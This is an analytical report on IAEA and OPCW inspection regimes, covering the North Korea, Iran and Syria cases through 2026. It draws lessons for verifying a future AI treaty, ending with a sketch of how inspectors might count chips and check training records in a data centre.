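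Under the model agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of the facilities that handle it. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find. On routine inspections they may visit only agreed points in declared facilities, usually with a day to a week's notice. The state can also reject individual inspectors.

The IAEA may seek a special inspection when it considers that the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, is inadequate. Inspectors can ask to see places the state never declared. But the two sides must first consult, and the inspectors get this extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state objects, the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it without delay. A state that still refuses is breaking its agreement, but the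 inspectors still have no access.

The IAEA has rarely used its power to carry out special inspections. Romania invited one in 1992 to expose secret work by its former communist government. North Korea refused one the following year.

After the 1991 war, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the IAEA, which was regularly visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines and their production of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. The state may insist on managed access, which lets it shield secrets unrelated to the inspection.

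The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report a state to the Security Council when the Board finds that the state has not complied. The agency can withdraw technical help and suspend the state's membership, but only the Council can impose sanctions binding on all UN members.

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually mean this combination of declarations and inspections. The declarations would probably list data centres and chips, and the agency would learn little from routine inspections about a data centre missing from the list.

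### North Korea and the two waste sites

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. IAEA scientists analysed samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have helped the agency work out how much plutonium North Korea had made.

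North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board looked at the American photographs in a closed session and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from its enemy. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

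The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council adopted resolution 825, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement, but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

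The special inspection never took place. In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history, which destroyed another source of evidence. That October the United States offered fuel oil and two new reactors in exchange for a freeze on the plutonium programme. Under this Agreed Framework, North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until much of the reactor project was complete. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the frozen facilities. The deal therefore secured a monitored freeze, which the special inspection alone could not have done, but left the questions about North Korea's past activities unanswered.

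### Leaving the treaty

The Agreed Framework broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that 89 days of its notice had already run in 1993, so only one remained.

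Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events. In its 1993 notice, North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the IAEA. The article does not specify who, if anyone, may reject a state's reasons.

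Many governments doubted that North Korea could pause its withdrawal notice for ten years and then resume it. The parties to the NPT have never agreed on North Korea's status, but the dispute is mostly about dates, since a new notice would have taken effect by April 2003. Once a state leaves the treaty, its safeguards agreement normally ends too. The state remains responsible for violations it committed as a party, as the UN Security Council affirmed in resolution 1887 of 2009, but inspectors lose their treaty right to investigate them.

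A similar clause in an AI treaty would give a state three months to prepare for the end of inspections, and the state would keep the chips and models it had built while it was a member. The treaty could require the state to accept inspections of that equipment after withdrawal, or to return hardware that other parties had supplied on condition of membership. These terms would still be difficult to enforce.

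### Sanctions and the end of the monitors

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Within a week, the Security Council adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and required it to meet the treaty's obligations whether or not it did. It also ordered North Korea to give the IAEA whatever access to people, documents and facilities the agency considered necessary. On paper, this gave inspectors wider rights than they had under the safeguards agreement.

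The order did not get inspectors into North Korea. They returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under a separate agreement that promised the country fuel and diplomatic concessions, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The Council tightened its sanctions after further tests, and by the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped imports of refined oil. North Korea tested six nuclear weapons between 2006 and 2017. The sanctions probably made the programme slower and more expensive, but they did not persuade the government to readmit inspectors.

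In 2009 the Council also created a panel of experts to investigate sanctions violations. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while 13 members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been examining reports that Russia was obtaining North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The panel's work ended on 30 April, but the sanctions remained in force. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

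Russia could stop the monitoring by blocking the renewal of the panel's mandate, which would otherwise expire, but repealing the sanctions would have required a new resolution and the agreement of the other permanent members. An inspectorate created by the Council would be similarly vulnerable if its mandate had an end date.

### The Council's demands on Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said it did not have to declare the plant yet, because Code 3.1 of its agreement then required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified Code 3.1, which requires the information as soon as a state decides to build.

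The IAEA investigated and found nuclear work that Iran should have reported. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran had been applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily since December 2003 and stopped doing so that month.

In July 2006 the Council demanded under Article 40 of the Charter that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions under Article 41. Several more resolutions followed. They required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, the separation of plutonium from used fuel, and heavy-water projects, and to give the IAEA the access it requested to verify the suspension. Iran replied that the NPT recognises its right to peaceful nuclear energy. But under Article 103 of the Charter the Council's orders took precedence over treaty rights, so Iran's argument was stronger politically than legally.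 Iran continued to enrich uranium.

### The 24-day procedure

The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, relaxed these demands. Iran reached it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67%, the level used in power reactors, and keep up to 300 kilograms of it. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted these limits for 15 years and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again.

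The deal also set a deadline for disputes over undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected banned activity at one, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify. If the answer did not satisfy the IAEA, it could request access, and Iran could offer another way to settle the matter. The two sides had 14 days from that request to agree. If they failed to agree, a commission of the deal's eight participants had up to seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by a vote of at least five members. Iran then had three days to comply, which set a limit of 24 days from the request.

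The United States, the three European states and the EU held five of the commission's eight votes, so they could require Iran to open a site even if Iran, Russia and China all objected. Iran could still refuse, but doing so would break the deal and risk the return of sanctions.

Critics thought 24 days was long enough to clean up a site, particularly since the period did not begin until the IAEA requested access. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. In 2003 inspectors had found such traces at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated while delaying their visit. But at another Tehran site, Lavizan-Shian, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors came in 2004, and their samples showed no nuclear material. After a 24-day delay, inspectors would probably have been more likely to find evidence of enrichment at a plant than of weapon design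 at an office where engineers used no uranium.

Iran refused the IAEA access to two suspected sites in January 2020 and relented only in August, after the agency's Board of Governors passed a critical resolution. Inspectors found uranium particles at both sites. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, and the remaining participants did not use the deal's 24-day procedure for resolving access disputes, so the case provides little evidence about whether that procedure would have worked.

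### How the UN sanctions returned

The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which asked the IAEA to verify Iran's commitments and reaffirmed that Iran must cooperate fully with the agency (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The Council agreed to end its earlier sanctions but added a way to bring them back, known as snapback.

A participant that believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Council. The earlier resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because any permanent member could block continued sanctions relief.

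The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members said it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Iran had by then exceeded several of the limits, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process by notifying the Council on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes on 19 September and failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire.

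Iran called the return of the sanctions "without legal basis, null and void" in a letter quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Russia and China also rejected it, arguing that the Europeans had not honoured their own commitments and had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and that resolution 2231 ended on schedule that October. The European states and the United States consider the restored resolutions binding.

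The text of resolution 2231 favours the European position. It required a notification from a participant that believed Iran was in serious breach, but did not require that participant to have complied with the deal itself. The objection about the dispute procedure has more support in the wording of the deal, but no court has ruled on it. If Russia and China do not enforce the sanctions, they will affect Iran less, whatever their legal status.

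Snapback is one of the few mechanisms that have stopped a permanent member of the UN Security Council from shielding another state from sanctions. The permanent members accepted it in advance for one agreement that restricted Iran. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting a similar arrangement for its own AI companies, though they might accept one for smaller states.

### How access was lost

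Iran had reduced the IAEA's access before the strikes of June 2025. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified Code 3.1, but inspectors continued to visit its declared enrichment plants. They also spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to Ynetnews.

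On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. MyJoyOnline reported that 19 states voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Governments disagree about whether the strikes were lawful. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger.

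Iran's parliament then voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the president signed the law a week later. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that a domestic decision could not change Iran's obligations under the NPT (UN News, 2025).

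Some inspections resumed. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return, including to the bombed sites. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to implement it. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding a report on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement that day. Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation.

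By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once except a power plant in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections once more. Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and in September.

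The strikes caused only part of the loss of access. Iran had been withholding cooperation for years, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement over a diplomatic resolution. But inspectors were visiting the main enrichment plants until the first attack, and Iran was opening most undamaged sites until the second. The strikes damaged the plants but had a serious drawback as a way of controlling Iran's uranium, because they left the agency unable to say where it was.

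### The missing uranium and the uninspected plant

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last estimate of Iran's most sensitive uranium as 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60%. By an IAEA standard, this amount would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article also reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remains at one site.

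Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much of its highly enriched uranium survived or whether any has been moved. The IAEA aims to detect within a month if enough of this material for one weapon goes missing, but by November 2026 it had not checked the stockpile for about 17 months. Satellite images have shown vehicles at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what they were carrying. The gap in the records would make it much easier for Iran to hide a diversion of uranium to a weapon, but it is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

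Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance finding, and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors were due to go the next day, but the Israeli attack began first (Libnanews, 2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works, or whether it contains nuclear material. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that diplomats suspect the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. If Iran had been applying modified Code 3.1, the agency would have received the plant's design when Iran decided to build it.

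### Iran's legal defence

Iran denies that it has suspended its obligations. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board on 9 September 2026 that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". He relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, citing Article 61, on obligations that become impossible to perform, and Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons.

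The impossibility argument has some force for a collapsed tunnel or a building that might contain unexploded bombs. But Article 61 covers the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to the treaty, and allows only a suspension if the impossibility is temporary. Neither explains why Iran cannot send a written report on its uranium, which the safeguards agreement also requires. Grossi similarly said in September that if damage is the problem, Iran should tell the agency what has changed and which places it cannot reach.

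International courts have interpreted the rule on changed circumstances narrowly, because otherwise states could easily escape their treaties. The change must transform the obligations that remain, and it must affect an essential basis of the parties' consent. Iran could argue that no state would have agreed to open its nuclear sites if it expected other members of the IAEA to bomb them. That is a serious argument, but the NPT does not promise that inspections will protect a state from attack, and the purpose of safeguards has not changed.

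Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, the Board can act when the IAEA is unable to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material, and in June 2025 the Board made that finding as well. Najafi also argued that the Board could not find non-compliance when the IAEA had never verified a diversion, but the agreement does not require this. If inspectors had to prove a diversion before anyone could act, a state could avoid the consequences by keeping them out.

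### The referral of September 2026

The IAEA's Statute required the Board to report its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but the Board waited more than a year. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint statement, published in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had deferred the report several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to tell Iran again to declare its uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). Over the next three months inspectors saw no nuclear facility in Iran.

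On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Reuters and AFP both reported the decision, and AFP's article in the Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), gives 23 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any action by the Council.

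bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the referral itself imposed no sanctions. The Council had restored its earlier sanctions a year before, so it had less left to threaten. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran was offering as a concession the verification that its safeguards agreement already required.

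The Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Grossi told the Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access and asked for that access without further delay, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

### Could inspections guide the next attack?

Iran has another objection, which does not depend on treaty law. It says the inspections are meant to find out how badly the strikes damaged its facilities, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»*. The United States and Israel could then use inspection data to choose which targets to hit again and to find the surviving uranium.

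The fear that inspections will help an attacker is reasonable even if the inspectors are honest. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities and chemical forms of Iran's uranium. The United States, which had bombed three of Iran's nuclear sites that June, is a member of the Board and receives its reports. UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq also showed how useful inspectors' knowledge can be to a government planning military action. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, since an inspector and an attacker would both want to know a data centre's location, power supply and cooling.

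Western powers answer that Iran cannot make its obligations conditional on its security. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western powers said that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from returning. Grossi also rejected the argument about danger to his staff. He noted that they work near the front line in Ukraine after negotiating practical arrangements, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران* (2026).

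These answers deal with the safety of the inspectors better than with what others might do with their findings. The IAEA, which already keeps much of its technical information confidential, could withhold exact locations from its reports and give the Board only its conclusions. But the Board would then have to trust conclusions it could not check, and Iran would have to trust the agency's staff. A promise from the United States and Israel not to attack would address the fear more directly, but safeguards law does not require one and the IAEA cannot make one for them.

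The two sides were still far from agreement when the Board met in November 2026. A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran, Russia and China told the Board on 18 November that full inspections also required credible guarantees against further attacks. They presented the visits to Bushehr as evidence of Iran's good faith, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported.

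The Western powers replied the next day in a statement accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They said inspectors had long been ready to return.

In a report circulated on 13 November, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Profile's *Россия, Китай и Иран увязали возобновление проверок МАГАТЭ в Иране* notes that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had demanded a separate protocol for inspecting bombed sites. The Cairo agreement had provided such procedures, but Iran cancelled it after ten weeks.

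## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 parties to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sends inspectors to check compliance, mostly through routine visits to sites that the host has declared. Any party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another party's territory, and every party has agreed in advance to admit the inspectors. By contrast, the IAEA needs a state's agreement each time it wants to carry out a special inspection.

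The Chemical Weapons Convention's provision for challenge inspections gives inspectors a stronger right of entry than any other multilateral treaty in force. People drafting AI treaties have borrowed the idea, although no party to the Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### From the request to the gate

Article IX of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets a party request a challenge inspection of any facility or location under another party's jurisdiction or control. The site can be civilian or military, declared or undeclared. The requesting state writes simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It must describe the suspected violation and provide "all appropriate information" on which the suspicion is based.

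The inspection then goes ahead unless three quarters of all the Executive Council's members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That requires 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may take part in the decision. In the UN Security Council, a single permanent member can block an inspection, but in the OPCW a suspected state would need the support of most of the Executive Council.

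Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The host must be told which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an international airport. The team cannot include nationals of the host or the requesting state, but the requesting state may send an observer if the host agrees.

The requesting state also proposes a perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can accept it or propose another within 24 hours of the team's arrival. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expected Syria to offer a much narrower perimeter. The Annex does not allow this, because the alternative must include the whole requested area. A host can use a wider perimeter to keep inspectors further from the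 buildings during negotiations, or to give them more ground to search.

The host state must bring the inspection team to the perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter after another 72 hours, the host's version becomes final. Even then, the host must let inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice included, a host can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and having to open it. The limits are shorter for sites the host has declared.

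In the meantime, the host records the vehicles that leave the site until the inspection team reaches the perimeter and takes over. The team can photograph traffic, inspect departing lorries, and take air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. It cannot search people or their private cars as they leave. Once the team has access, it has 84 hours to inspect the site unless the host agrees to an extension.

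### What managed access lets a host hide

The convention entitles inspectors to enter the site, but they must negotiate what they see inside. Under managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention. It may also ask inspectors to visit only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

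A host that shields an item from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors state in their final report, which goes to every party, how much access they had.

The Executive Council reviews the report and decides whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If a violator does not correct the problem, the conference of all the parties can suspend some of that state's rights, recommend collective measures, or take a grave case to the Security Council. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that these collective measures do not include force.

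### How American law narrows the promise

The United States ratified the convention in 1997 and passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act the following year. Under the act, the government must first ask the owner or operator of a private site for consent, which they may refuse for any reason. If they refuse, the government needs a warrant from a judge. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

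The convention's negotiators foresaw that inspections could conflict with constitutional limits on searches. Part X requires the greatest possible access "taking into account any constitutional obligations" on property, searches and seizures, and the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. But the evidence needed for a warrant may belong to a foreign intelligence service that does not want to share it with an American court. A judge could therefore refuse a warrant for an inspection even if the request satisfied the OPCW. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty in the United States.

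The act also lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility, public or private, if he determines that it may threaten national security interests. This is much harder to reconcile with the convention, because Article IX requires each party to permit the inspection and only the Executive Council can stop it. Under Part X, a state can protect its national security by limiting what inspectors see (managed access), but it cannot cancel the visit. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so a presidential refusal would probably breach the convention even though it would be lawful in the United States.

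The act also prohibits sending any sample taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW relies on a network of approved laboratories in different countries, partly so that no state has to trust another's analysis. No President has had to refuse a challenge inspection. But any government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite the American law, and the United States would be poorly placed to object.

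### Why nobody has requested an inspection

A state that requests an inspection may face one in return. Greengarden suggests that several states could make a joint request, so that none of them becomes the obvious target for retaliation, and thinks the Executive Council would block a groundless request made in revenge. He may be too confident about this, because the target's supporters would have to gather 31 votes in half a day to block any request, whether serious or retaliatory.

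Governments may also want to protect their intelligence sources. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still producing chemical weapons and holding several thousand tonnes of them, but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist whom Greengarden cites, suspected that the United States did not want to reveal how it got its information. American officials may also have been less certain than they sounded.

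If inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim that they have cleared it. In Syria, the Executive Council ordered the OPCW to inspect Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, twice a year. These were not challenge inspections, and Syria delayed the first by about a month, citing security. Neither of the two inspections in 2017 detected any listed chemicals. The United States, France and Britain still bombed the centre in April 2018, saying that it was part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection first. But a government already convinced that a site is making weapons may see little benefit in an inspection that could again find nothing.

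Most parties have also preferred less confrontational ways of settling doubts. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, says it treated many failures to carry out the convention as administrative problems and offered help, avoiding the word "non-compliance" so as not to antagonise the governments concerned. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used. Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued this at the OPCW as non-compliance.

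China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the convention's text supports the EU's view. Under Article IX, parties "should, whenever possible" consult first, "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. The negotiators changed an earlier "shall" to "should". Even so, the disagreement gives a suspected state another way to argue that a request is improper.

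A more favourable explanation is that challenge inspections deter violations, so nobody needs to request one. This is hard to test, because successful deterrence leaves no evidence. The threat of inspection may well have discouraged some governments from using undeclared factories. But it did not deter Syria, which kept undeclared weapons for years, and it presumably weakens the longer governments go without requesting an inspection.

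Only a party to the convention can request a challenge inspection, so the OPCW's staff cannot start one. Busch and Pilat nevertheless faulted the OPCW for not using challenge inspections, according to a review of their book by NDU Press (2018). The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) cites a 2003 instruction from its first review conference that the staff maintain a high standard of readiness. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged the parties to set a precedent by requesting a challenge inspection.

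### Syria joins under threat

The case for a challenge inspection was strongest in Syria. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 civilians by Asharq Al-Awsat's count. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then arranged for Syria to join the convention immediately, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. Syria submitted its accession on 14 September and became a party a month later.

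Syria's consent was doubtful, as Iraq's had been in 1991. The United States had threatened a strike that the Security Council had not authorised, so Syria could have argued that the threat made its accession void, but it never did. President Bashar al-Assad said he had acted because of Russia's proposal, not because of American threats.

The Security Council gave Syria's obligations a second legal basis in resolution 2118, which it passed unanimously on 27 September 2013. The Council found that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace and security, and ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. The resolution bases these orders on the duty of UN members under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. It does not invoke Chapter VII for them, although Trapp places the resolution under that chapter. The Council said it would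 impose Chapter VII measures if Syria disobeyed, but that would have required another vote, which Russia could veto.

The OPCW's Executive Council had adopted its own decision on Syria shortly before. The Council instructed inspectors to visit any other site that a party linked to the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to stop such a visit, so this right was even stronger than the right to an ordinary challenge inspection, but no party used it.

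### The declared stockpile and the undeclared one

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. During the country's civil war, a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations took only about a year to oversee their removal and disable the declared production facilities. The removal kept both sides in the war from using these agents, and other countries destroyed most of them abroad.

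In 2014, new reports emerged of attacks with toxic chemicals, and the OPCW began to doubt that Syria's declaration was complete. Its Director-General set up two teams, one to establish whether attacks had happened and one to examine the declaration. Both relied on Syria's consent, although the convention already provided for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. According to Trapp, states feared the political risks of invoking these procedures, and a failed attempt could have damaged them. The teams could start work without a confrontation, but their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support.

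The Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several of them, including the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia rejected their findings and vetoed the renewal of their mandate several times that autumn, which ended the investigation.

Russia has no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria, though some governments argued that this amounted to amending the convention. By January 2026 the new team set up to do this had identified the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a state in this way.

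Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the violator. This explanation fits Syria better than the idea that states feared exposing their intelligence, since victims had published thousands of videos of the attacks. Russia alone could not have blocked a request for an inspection, but it could have protected Syria in the Security Council if Syria had refused entry.

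### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to look for what he had hidden. His government had declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By early January 2026, OPCW teams had visited 23 sites, and Syria's representative said their access was unrestricted. Mines and other hazards still made some sites dangerous.

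In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Syrian government put the number at more than 70 and said the material found with them included ingredients for sarin. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and approved plans to destroy part of this stockpile, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

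In August, the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that it had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria. The bombs were empty, as Defence24 points out, and the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 outstanding questions about Syria's original declaration. Inspectors found more suspected equipment in November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, quotes the Director-General's praise for the government. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, arranged interviews with witnesses, and opened sites that inspectors could not enter before.

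Inspectors in Iraq also learned a great deal after General Hussein Kamel defected. In both countries, people who knew the programme or controlled its records were at least as useful as the formal right to enter a building. Earlier challenge inspections might have found some of Syria's hidden weapons, but only if the requesting states had known where to send the inspectors and Assad had let them in.

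### Managed access in a data centre

The rules of managed access could partly work for AI. As an example with invented figures, suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and one party suspected that a data centre in another was preparing to exceed the limit. The host claimed that the centre had 20,000 chips, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together, those chips would need about 145 days to reach the limit, but 100,000 of them would need only about 29 days. Inspectors would therefore want to count the chips.

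Inspectors could check the host's declared chip count without learning anything about the model. The host could cover its screens and let the inspectors count the racks. Staff would then open racks that the inspectors chose at random, so that the inspectors could count the chips inside and check the serial numbers. If one rack in ten held more chips than the host had declared, a random sample of 50 racks would miss all of them in only about one inspection in 200.

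Training records are harder to check. Inspectors could compare the building's electricity use with logs of which chips worked on which task. They could also pick a short stretch of the training run and have the developer repeat it from a saved copy of the model, on an isolated computer in the building. The computer would compare the result with the next saved copy and display only whether the two matched, just as a chemical analysis can show only whether a sample contains a listed substance. The model's weights would never leave the site or appear on a screen.

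Both sides would have to trust that computer. The inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to show a match, and the host would worry that the inspectors had altered it to copy the weights. Repeating a training run can produce slightly different results, so the test would need a margin of error, which a cheat might exploit. The test would also cover only the training the developer had recorded.

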